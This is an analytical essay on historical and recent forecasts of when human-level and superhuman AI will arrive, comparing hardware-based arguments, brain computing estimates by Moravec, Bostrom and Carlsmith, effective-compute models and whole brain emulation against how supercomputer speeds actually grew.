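# Forecasts of when superhuman AI arrives, and how uncertainty about software progress affects them

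## What a forecast of superhuman AI has to estimate

A forecast of superhuman AI is an estimate of when machines will outdo people at intellectual work in general, rather than at single tasks such as chess. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have made such forecasts since the 1950s. The detailed ones mostly depend on hardware and software. The hardware question is how much computing power a machine needs to match a human mind, and when researchers will be able to afford it. Software means the programs and learning methods that turn computing power into intelligent behaviour. Hardware has a long record of steady growth that forecasters can extrapolate. Early forecasters had no such record for software, and most of the disagreement about dates comes from that lack of data.

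Forecasters also differ over what they are dating, so two of them can give dates years apart even if they disagree only about the definition. Human-level AI usually means AI that can do virtually all the intellectual work a human can, and superintelligence exceeds that level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He meant this to exclude companies and the scientific community, because there are things a person can do that they can't, such as hold a conversation in real time. David Chalmers (2010), also a philosopher, distinguished three levels in *The Singularity*. His "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, his "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and his "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human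 as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers's lowest level is easier to reach than human-level AI in the usual sense, because an average person cannot do the work of a surgeon or a number theorist.

Forecasters can measure hardware by a computer's speed in operations per second (ops), or in FLOP/s when they count arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. They compare machines in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Bostrom starts from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops. To project such figures forward, people use Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore projected in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every twelve months until 1975. In 1975 he revised his projection to a doubling every two years.

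Bostrom pointed out that Moore's law is ambiguous about what doubles and how quickly. He preferred to read it as a claim about computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Over ten years, that quantity would increase about a thousandfold if it doubled every twelve months, about a hundredfold if it doubled every eighteen months, and 32-fold if it doubled every two years.

Finally, a forecast is better stated as a probability distribution over years than as a single year, which hides how unsure the forecaster is. People often summarize the distribution by its median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Without a distribution, a forecast is easy to misread. The abstract of Bostrom's paper outlined "the case for believing" in superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, which a reader could easily take for a prediction of 2033 at the latest.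 In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he gave it less than a 50% chance by then, which means his median was after 2033.

The *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, published in 2023 by the research group Epoch AI, gives a full probability distribution for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution if people deployed it widely. With default settings, the model gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90% chance by 2084. The 90% date is 55 years after the median, while the 10% date is only four years before it, a difference that the median alone would not reveal. Epoch AI cautioned that the output illustrates what extrapolated trends imply and is not its researchers' overall view. Less precise statements can still give part of a distribution. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level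 AI within three decades but put its chance before 2100 at over one half, so his median fell somewhere between about 2040 and 2100.

### Good, Simon and Vinge

The idea that human-level machines would lead quickly to superhuman ones goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

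Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts of many early predictions, found that in 1959 Good guessed a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years.

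Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the best-known forecast of the period, that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often quote the line from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, because in the same passage Simon expects people to keep a comparative advantage in work such as handling rough physical environments or serving customers face to face. That doubt seems fair but not decisive, because comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, and a person can have it even against a machine that is better at everything.

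Good called his dates guesses, but Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, based his forecast mostly on the steady growth of hardware over the preceding decades. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it might happen. Three depend largely on better hardware: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", and close links between people and computers. The fourth is biological enhancement of the brain.

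### The hardware argument

Carl Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, found versions of one argument in Vinge, in the roboticist Hans Moravec and in Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist. In outline it runs:

1. Computer hardware will keep improving exponentially, and within several decades processing power greater than the human brain's will be inexpensive.
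2. If human-level processing power were inexpensive, researchers would probably develop the software for human-level AI, and then for superhuman AI, within about two decades.
3. So there will probably be human-level AI before 2060.

Other versions use different dates. Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, allowed until 2040 for the cheap hardware and another thirty years for the software. He then added the premise that human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion, and arrived at 2070. All the versions share the looser conclusion that human-level AI will probably arrive this century.

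The hardware premise rests on the trend and on an estimate of how much computing the brain does. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines to have enough power in the 2020s. Price matters because a single supercomputer as powerful as the brain, owned by a weapons laboratory, does little for AI if AI researchers cannot run experiments on it. Bostrom allowed up to ten years between the first such machine and its use by AI researchers. Sandberg was unenthusiastic about the argument as a whole but judged this premise "pretty plausible".

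Critics have mostly disputed the software premise. Moravec based it on history, since he thought the performance of AI programs tended to improve at the pace at which researchers got faster computers. Bostrom added that the machines of the 1970s had about the computing power of an insect, so their failure to think like people was no evidence about what bigger machines could do. This answers an objection, but it gives no reason to expect the software in twenty years rather than in eighty. Chalmers thought the history of AI showed that the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, and that nobody had come close to finding them. Staff at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the risks of advanced AI, likewise suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight". Sandberg noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without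 an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

The forecast depends heavily on the estimate for software. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident of cheap brain-level hardware by 2040 and 60% confident that, given the hardware, the software will follow within twenty years. The argument then supports a probability of 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, for human-level AI by 2060. The hardware premise has better evidence, but even certainty about it would raise the probability only to 60%, whereas lowering confidence in the software to 30% would reduce it to 27%.

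Forecasting a date for superintelligence also requires estimating how long it would take to get from human-level AI to something far beyond it. Estimates vary widely. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, observed that if computer speed kept doubling every two years, human-level machines could think more than a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years, even with no improvement in their software. Chalmers allowed for decades, but thought "within years" was not unreasonable. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, guessed less than a year, mainly because human-level AI could itself do software research.

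### When the later input sets the date

The hardware argument treats hardware and software as separate requirements, each of which somebody must meet. Bostrom's essay of 2000 is explicit about this. An artificial intelligence needs hardware, software and input/output devices such as cameras and robot arms. He considered the last of these available already, which leaves two. On this threshold picture the arrival date is simply the later of two dates:

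arrival = max(hardware date, software date)

Suppose the hardware is ready in year 4 and the software in year 6. Human-level AI then arrives in year 6, and a two-year delay in the software pushes arrival to year 8. If the software is instead ready in year 4 and the hardware in year 6, the same delay doesn't change when human-level AI arrives, because the software is still ready by the time the hardware is.

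Vinge expected the software to arrive later than the hardware. He thought writing it would involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", so machines with minds would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Anna Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, inferred that by the time the software exists, there may be enough hardware to run it at far more than human speed. If computing power doubles every two years, software that arrives ten years after the hardware it needs could run on computers 32 times more powerful than necessary. After twenty years, they would be about a thousand times more powerful. Shulman and Sandberg concluded from this that late AI would bring a more abrupt change than early AI.

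On the threshold picture, human-level AI requires both the hardware and the software to be ready, so its median arrival date can be later than the median for either one. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that the hardware will be ready by 2040, and the same odds for the software. If the two are independent, the chance that both will be ready by then is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The median for human-level AI is the year by which each has about a 71% chance of being ready, which could be much later than 2040 if the distributions have long tails.

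### When software and hardware multiply

More recent models drop the idea of a separate software date. Davidson assumes that some amount of computation, possibly enormous, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the methods of 2020. (His target is AI that could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.) Better software then does one thing: it reduces the amount of computation the job takes. If the methods of 2025 get as much out of one operation as those of 2020 got out of ten, a training run in 2025 counts for ten times its physical size. The adjusted figure is effective compute:

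effective compute = software efficiency × physical compute

Physical compute is in turn the money spent on the training run multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys. AI arrives when the product passes the requirement, as in Epoch AI's model. These models estimate the total number of operations needed to train an AI, measured in FLOP, whereas the brain-based forecasts estimated the operations per second needed to run a mind, measured in FLOP/s.

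Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add when expressed in orders of magnitude. Suppose human-level AI needs a million times (six orders of magnitude) more effective compute than the largest training run of year 0, and physical compute and software efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude a year. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2, close to the estimate of roughly 3.5 a year for software in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). Effective compute then grows by one order of magnitude a year, so human-level AI arrives in year 6.

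If software research stalls for the first two years, growth in hardware and spending still closes one order of magnitude in that time. The other five take five more years at the full rate, so the two-year stall delays arrival by one year, from year 6 to year 7. In general, if software efficiency grows by *s* orders of magnitude a year and physical compute by *h*, a stall of *d* years that ends before arrival delays it by *d* × *s* / (*s* + *h*) years.

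| Arrival of human-level AI | Software on schedule | Software two years late | Software never improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, hardware ready in year 4, software in year 6 | year 6 | year 8 | never |
| Threshold, software ready in year 4, hardware in year 6 | year 6 | year 6 | never |
| Trade-off, six orders of magnitude to close | year 6 | year 7 | year 12 |

The two pictures differ most in the last column. If AI needs an insight that nobody has, no number of chips will make up for it on the threshold picture, but on the trade-off picture enough chips always will eventually. That assumes hardware and spending keep growing, which is a large assumption over twelve years.

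Which picture fits depends on what kind of software is missing. Davidson explicitly assumes that AI will be developed by improving and scaling up existing machine-learning methods, "not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms". He also assumes that capabilities improve continuously with research effort, and he does not model training data as a separate input. Someone who agrees with what Chalmers wrote in 2010, that the right algorithms are still to be found, will reject the framework because of its first assumption, even if they accept all its growth rates.

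The two pictures can also apply in sequence. A forecaster then has to date the discovery of a method that works at all, and estimate how fast later improvements reduce the computing power it needs. Older forecasts hint at this. Vinge mentioned, as a far-fetched possibility, a human-equivalent mind that runs slowly on hardware weaker than the brain. Bostrom put the hardware requirement at 10^14 to 10^17 ops, depending on how well programmers could optimise the simulation of groups of neurons. In his range, better software could cut the hardware requirement by up to a factor of a thousand, although his forecast otherwise treats the two separately.

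## Estimating the brain's computing power and when machines would match it

Nobody can measure a brain's computing power directly, because neurons don't execute instructions. Moravec and Bostrom each estimated it indirectly in 1998 papers, and their estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand.

### Moravec's retina

Moravec looked for a piece of the nervous system whose job machines could already do. He settled on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It picks out edges and movement before it sends signals on to the rest of the brain, and robot vision programs did much the same with video images. His calculation has four steps:

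1. The retina sends its output down about a million nerve fibres, each of which reports edges or motion in one small patch of the image. One image therefore takes a million detections.
2. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes 10^7 detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 10^14.

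That is 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without modelling each one.

Moravec checked his retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess computation was equivalent to roughly 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took how closely the two were matched as support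 for his estimate. I would not give this check much weight, because nobody has measured that fraction. If the retina had suggested 10^16 instructions a second for the brain, Moravec could have assumed that Kasparov used about a three-thousandth of his brainpower instead.

The step from retina to brain matters more. In a comment published with Moravec's paper, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a flat, highly optimised and fairly stereotyped structure, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. He also preferred to compare neuron counts. The brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina 10^8, so the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger by this measure. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure could be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but this looks like a slip, because a smaller multiplier gives a lower figure, 10^12 to 10^13.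 Moravec replied that volume is the better guide, since two small neurons can evolve as easily as one twice the size. He allowed that the retina might pack in either more or less computation than other brain tissue, so he did not know whether his estimate was too high or too low.

### Bostrom's multiplication

For his upper figure, Bostrom ignored what the tissue accomplishes and counted its signals. He multiplied the number of neurons, the synapses (connections) on each neuron, the signals that cross each synapse per second and the bits of information in each signal:

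10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom rounded this to 10^17 ops. The product is actually in bits per second, a measure of communication, and he counted each bit as one operation.

Sandberg's comment contains a similar count with larger units. He grouped the cortex into about 10^8 columns of around 100 neurons and connected each column to 1% of the others, which gives 10^14 links. At 100 spikes a second and one instruction per spike, the total is 10^16 instructions per second. Grouping neurons this way is enough to lower Bostrom's estimate by an order of magnitude. Moravec distrusted all such counts, arguing that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

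Bostrom treated his own figure as close to an upper bound and Moravec's as a lower bound. He argued that the brain seems to be very redundant, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise. He also considered whether a simulation would have to track the timing of signals to a thousandth of a second, which would multiply the requirement by ten. He did not change his estimate, because his other inputs looked too high and a tenfold increase would add only three to five years to the forecast.

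He recognised that the lower bound holds only if programmers know what a thousand neurons do well enough to replace them with a shortcut that takes less computation. If they can learn this only by first building a whole artificial brain, they will find the shortcut too late to help with the first human-level AI.

### Redoing the dates

The waiting time follows from the number of doublings between Bostrom's starting speed, 1.5 × 10^12 ops in December 1997, and the target:

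years to wait = doubling time × log2(target / (1.5 × 10^12))

| Target (ops) | Doublings | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if speed doubles every 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | start of 2014 | start of 2022 | 2015 to 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | spring of 2015 | start of 2024 | none given |

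Bostrom's date of 2008 for the lower target is about a year later than the arithmetic gives. For the upper target, starting from 10^17 gives dates one or two years earlier than his. His dates fit the unrounded product, 2.5 × 10^17, so he probably used that figure in the calculation and rounded it only in the text.

The discrepancy is small because computing power grows exponentially. A thousandfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by ten doublings, which take ten years at the faster rate and fifteen at the slower. This holds only while the doubling continues, and Bostrom doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about 2012. Both of his dates for the upper target are later than that.

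In his 2000 essay, Bostrom used a longer doubling time of two years and still expected machines to reach the upper figure of 10^17 ops before 2019, because he started from Blue Gene. IBM was planning this supercomputer for about 2005, and it was supposed to exceed 10^15 ops. Going from there to 10^17 takes 6.6 doublings, or a little over thirteen years.

### Later estimates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most widely known forecast of this kind in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He collected estimates for several brain regions, including Moravec's for the retina, and found that they implied 10^14 to 10^15 calculations a second for the whole brain. To be conservative, he used 10^16 as the requirement for reproducing what the brain's regions do. He estimated that copying a particular person's brain, down to the complex behaviour of individual neurons, would take about 10^19. Forbes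 reported in *Long Live AI* (2005) that he expected 10^16 calculations a second to be available for $1,000 by around 2020.

Kurzweil also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, conversing so well that judges could not tell it from a person. He predicted that the singularity, a profound and disruptive change in human capability, would come in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the 2045 date from hardware projections. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second, as much as Kurzweil attributed to all living human brains together. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's new machines would have a billion times that capacity. AI Impacts objected that the argument doesn't explain why the singularity would require a billion times humanity's capacity, when new machines would already match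 all of humanity in the early 2030s. The objection seems right, because Kurzweil gave little reason to tie the singularity to that amount of hardware rather than a much smaller one.

Simulating the brain in more detail requires more computing power. In 2005 the Blue Brain project set out to model a column of 10,000 neurons on a machine running at 2.28 × 10^13 FLOP/s. In a postscript that year, Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain in the same detail would need about 2 × 10^19 ops, two orders of magnitude above his original ceiling. That figure may be too low, because it corresponds to about a million columns, or 10^10 neurons. With his own count of 10^11 neurons, it would be ten times higher.

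The range had not narrowed by 2020, when the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the question for the funder Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than thirty experts, and his report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), considered four methods. One adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms, as Bostrom did, and another scales up from a region that machines can imitate, as Moravec did. A third uses the brain's energy supply to help set an upper limit on its computation, since erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The last, which he discussed only briefly, starts from how much information the parts of the brain can send one another.

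Carlsmith found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, based mainly on the first method. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. The plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, one more than Bostrom's. He gave less weight to scaling up from the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody knows what it takes to replicate the retina fully. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells imply higher numbers, but he considered these even weaker evidence. He also warned that the experts he happened to speak to may have leaned towards low estimates.

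Carlsmith's figures are for computing power that would be *enough*, given the right software. A machine might need much less, since the brain may not do a task in the way that takes the least computing power. Arithmetic is the extreme case. Moravec rated the brain at 10^14 instructions a second, but estimated that a person doing general calculation manages less than one.

### How the hardware forecasts turned out

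The TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993 by their speed on Linpack, a standard test in which they solve large systems of equations. IBM's BlueGene/L led TOP500's *June 2005* list with 1.37 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the *June 2018* list with 1.22 × 10^17 FLOP/s. It was the first system to pass 10^17, according to ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ* (2018), although the Chinese machine TaihuLight had been 7% short of that mark for two years. According to Carlsmith, Nvidia's V100, a chip that AI researchers commonly used, cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed about 10^14 FLOP/s.

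| Forecast | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: 10^14 on the fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | By June 2005 |
| Bostrom: 10^17 on the fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | By June 2018 |
| Moravec: 10^14 in a home computer | Before 2030 | About $10,000 for the chip alone in 2020 |
| Kurzweil: 10^16 for $1,000 | Around 2020 | About 10^13 for $1,000 in 2020 |

Bostrom's supercomputer dates have proved quite accurate. Between December 1997 and June 2018 the top speed doubled about every 15 months, midway between the two doubling times he assumed. The forecast he made in 2000 was also right, but with some luck. BlueGene/L reached only 2.8 × 10^14 in TOP500's *November 2005* list, well below the 10^15 he had expected from IBM, but speeds grew faster than the two-year doubling he had assumed, which made up the difference.

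Supercomputer speeds have since grown more slowly. The Chinese machine LineShine took first place in TOP500's June 2026 list with 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is eighteen times the speed Summit reached eight years earlier, or a doubling about every 23 months. Had speeds doubled at that pace from the beginning, supercomputers would not have reached 10^17 FLOP/s until 2028. LineShine would need to be nine times faster to run the whole-brain simulation that Bostrom extrapolated from Blue Brain.

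Kurzweil's price forecast missed by a factor of about a thousand, but Moravec's could still come true. Moravec imagined a machine whose "brain" cost about $1,000. To reach that by 2030, the price would have to fall tenfold from that of the V100 in 2020, halving every three years rather than every year as he had expected.

Summit contained more than 26,000 V100 chips. By 2018, thirteen years after BlueGene/L, a researcher could get about 10^14 FLOP/s from just one of them. A laboratory that could afford a few dozen weaker chips would have had that much computing power earlier, so Bostrom was reasonable to allow up to ten years for it to reach AI researchers.

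In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, Moravec described a simple model of AI research. He supposed that 1,000 researchers each have a workstation that costs $100,000 a year with full support, starts at 10^8 instructions a second and doubles in speed every year. The workstations reach 10^14 instructions a second in year 20, which is 2017 if year 1 is 1998. If the funders instead kept only ten researchers and gave each a supercomputer, those machines would reach the same speed in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. But he assumed that the full group of 1,000 would have human-level AI as soon as their machines were fast enough, and nobody had human-level AI in 2018.

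Both forecasters expected AI researchers to wait behind other users for the biggest machines. Moravec asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to create one artificial human when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. AI has since moved ahead of other users in getting new hardware. Shilov (2026) reported in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that AI data centres were absorbing so much of it by November 2026 that the TOP500 list had its fewest new systems in 33 years. Epoch AI's estimate of installed AI computing, cited by 翁 (2026) in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, exceeds the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so together they would perform about 1.5 × 10^22. That is the raw speed of 150,000 brains at Bostrom's ceiling, or 150 million at Moravec's figure.

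These successes are evidence about the growth of computing power, but they provide little evidence about how much of it the brain uses. The supercomputer Summit would have passed 10^17 operations a second in 2018 whether a human mind needs 10^13 or 10^21.

### What the estimates leave out

A chip's speed in operations per second depends on how precise each operation must be. Summit's Linpack score works out at less than 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s for each V100, about a twentieth of the speed Carlsmith gives for the same chip, mostly because Linpack requires high-precision arithmetic. Neural networks tolerate lower precision, which the chip handles much faster. Bostrom allowed only five bits per signal, so Carlsmith's figure is probably the fairer comparison with a brain, but the choice of figure changes a machine's rating by more than four doublings.

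Matching the brain also requires enough memory. Moravec estimated that the brain's synapses store about 10^14 bytes. Computers had long had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, so he expected the speed and memory requirements to be met together. Bostrom likewise treated speed as the critical constraint. But memory did limit a brain simulation that Carlsmith mentions. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes that described its synapses, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

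The most important omission from both methods is training, because they estimate only the computing power needed to run a mind. Developers create modern AI by training a neural network, which means running it on an enormous number of examples and adjusting it as they go. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, played almost five million games against itself during training.

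Even a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would need thirty years to learn what a thirty-year-old has learned, if its hardware ran at the speed of a brain. To train it in three months, its developers would need 120 times the computing power, assuming they could speed up its experience to match.

Moravec partly foresaw this. He expected manufacturers to train robots on large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in each robot, and then copy the result into every unit. By his figures, a robot that needs 10^14 instructions a second might need a training computer capable of 10^17, but his forecast for the 2020s covers only the computer in the robot.

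## How early forecasters dated the software

In his 2000 essay, Bostrom wrote that the software problem was harder to analyse rigorously than the hardware problem. He added that this counted equally against people who were sure AI was very far away. Forecasters still needed a date for the software, or at least a reason to think it would not lag far behind the hardware. They looked for evidence in the record of AI programs, in neuroscience, in evolution and in the field's own failures.

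### Software that keeps pace with hardware

Moravec argued that better hardware brings better software. His evidence was mainly what robot vision programs could do at each computer speed, which he measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

| Speed (MIPS) | What vision programs could do, or soon would |
|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background |
| 10 | Follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles did |
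| 100 | Follow a road |
| 1,000 | Sense three-dimensional surroundings coarsely |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

Moravec found a similar pattern in programs that read text. Good ones appeared at the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS. They relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, but once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition also fitted the pattern. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which had learned to recognise words from hundreds of hours of recordings and ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry.

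In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec also explains why AI had stagnated. AI researchers had worked with about 1 MIPS of computing power for several decades. Their machines cost $10 million in the mid-1960s but only $10,000 by the late 1980s, and this thousandfold drop in spending per machine roughly cancelled the growth in computing power per dollar. Personal computers then went from 10 MIPS in 1993 to over 100 in 1997, and AI began to improve again.

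This history is decent evidence that AI needed faster machines, since decades of programming at 1 MIPS achieved so little, but it is much weaker evidence that faster machines are enough. As computers got faster, programs also moved from hand-written rules to learning from examples, so Moravec's table reflects new ideas as well as new hardware. The table covers only perception and stops at 10,000 MIPS, where he admitted that "the data fades". He put the brain at 100 million MIPS, so he was extending a pattern that covered four orders of magnitude by another four, and applying it to abilities such as reasoning and planning that the table doesn't include.

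Moravec's remarks about learning have held up better than his extrapolation. He expected learning to matter more as computers grew more powerful, because setting a program's many adjustable parameters by hand would be too much work.

### Learning how the brain learns

To get the software, Bostrom proposed that researchers work out how the brain learns and program a computer to learn in the same way. He thought this might persuade sceptics who would not be convinced by Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge into which a team had been typing facts and rules for over a decade. The researchers would need the brain's learning rules, a suitable initial network and plenty of sensory input. Cameras and microphones could already supply the input, and he guessed that the brain used only a few learning rules, perhaps two or three.

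The initial network worried Bostrom more. If evolution had wired up each mental ability separately, programmers would have to copy a hopelessly complicated design. His main evidence against separate wiring was the plasticity of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does most high-level processing. In a 1988 experiment, neuroscientists rerouted visual signals into the part of newborn ferrets' brains that normally handles sound, and it became sensitive to visual features. A 1997 experiment showed that people blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. When one area of a young child's cortex is damaged, other areas can often take over its work.

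Bostrom added that the cortex has much the same structure across regions and even across species. He also argued that humans had pulled ahead of other apes too quickly for natural selection to have encoded much detail in the extra cortical tissue. He concluded that the cortex starts out as a fairly general learning device, and that researchers might need to know rather little neuroscience to imitate it.

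The hippocampus, an older part of the brain, is an exception. People who lose it can no longer learn new facts or remember new events, and no other region takes over. Whales and dolphins have larger cortices than humans but no comparable language, so a large general-purpose cortex is evidently not enough. Bostrom suggested that the missing ingredient could be something simple, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. Even if he was right, finding it could take a long time.

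His estimate was "a wild guess: something like fifteen years", which meant 2012. He pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and had since come a long way, and that researchers would soon have better instruments. But he had no measure of how much of the work was done, so he could not use past progress to estimate how much time remained.

The guess had surprisingly little effect on his forecast. Bostrom allowed ten years for the fastest machines to reach AI researchers. With that delay, the hardware would arrive in 2014 to 2018 on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. On Bostrom's higher estimate it could take until 2034, about the end of the "first third" of the century that he named in his abstract. In both cases the software would be ready first, unless AI researchers got their machines early, so his dates depend mostly on hardware.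 If he had guessed thirty years for the neuroscience, the software would have arrived in 2027, later than the hardware on Moravec's estimate, and would have determined the date.

In postscripts to the paper, Bostrom reported in 2005 that neuroscience was advancing quickly but that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough, and in 2008 he reported no major breakthrough either. By 2012, no machine learned the way the brain does. Developers later made most of their progress with backpropagation, which Bostrom had set aside as biologically unrealistic. This method compares a network's output with the correct answer, then works backwards through the network, adjusting each connection to reduce the error.

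Bostrom had two practical objections to backpropagation. It worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but training time rose sharply as they grew. It also needed someone to supply the correct answers, which seemed possible only for specialised tasks. Faster chips largely solved the first problem. Language models largely avoid the second, because they learn by predicting the next word of a text, which already contains the answer. Bostrom's broader idea, that a fairly uniform network could learn most of what it needs from experience, has held up better than the date he forecast.

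By 2000 he had become more cautious. He stressed that a brain-inspired system would start with a toddler's ability to learn and would need an education. He no longer gave a separate date for the neuroscience, and asked readers only to take seriously the possibility that all the requirements would be met within fifty years.

### Copying a brain

The same essay described a way to get the software without discovering how thinking works. Researchers would scan a human brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer, an approach called whole brain emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation*, by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), is the fullest study of the idea and grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford. They argued that an emulator needs a database of the brain's parts and connections, and rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. They said it doesn't need to explain why the brain is intelligent,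 much as a person can copy out a text in a language they can't read.

The computing power required depends on how much detail the model must include. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished eleven levels of detail and multiplied the number of quantities to track by the operations each needs per time step and the number of steps per second. For a model that includes the chemistry inside each neuron (level 6), they counted 10^18 quantities, 10^3 operations for each and 10^4 steps per second, for a total of 10^25 FLOP/s. They then worked out the earliest year in which $1 million would buy that much. The price of computing fell tenfold every 3.7 years on the trend for supercomputers and every 6.4 years on the trend for ordinary computers.

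| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Each neuron's firing | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Electrical state of the parts of each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Chemical concentrations as well | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
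| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic, and two suspected that the first emulations would need level 8 or 9. The majority's range spans seven orders of magnitude in computing power, or 25 years on the faster trend and 45 on the slower. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is enough. This follows from the faster trend, but on the slower one it requires spending $1 billion instead of $1 million, which moves the date from 2068 to 2049.

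The faster trend has already proved too optimistic. It implied that level 4 would be affordable in 2019, but at the price Carlsmith gives for Nvidia's V100, $1 million in 2020 would have bought chips with a total speed of about 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of what level 4 requires.

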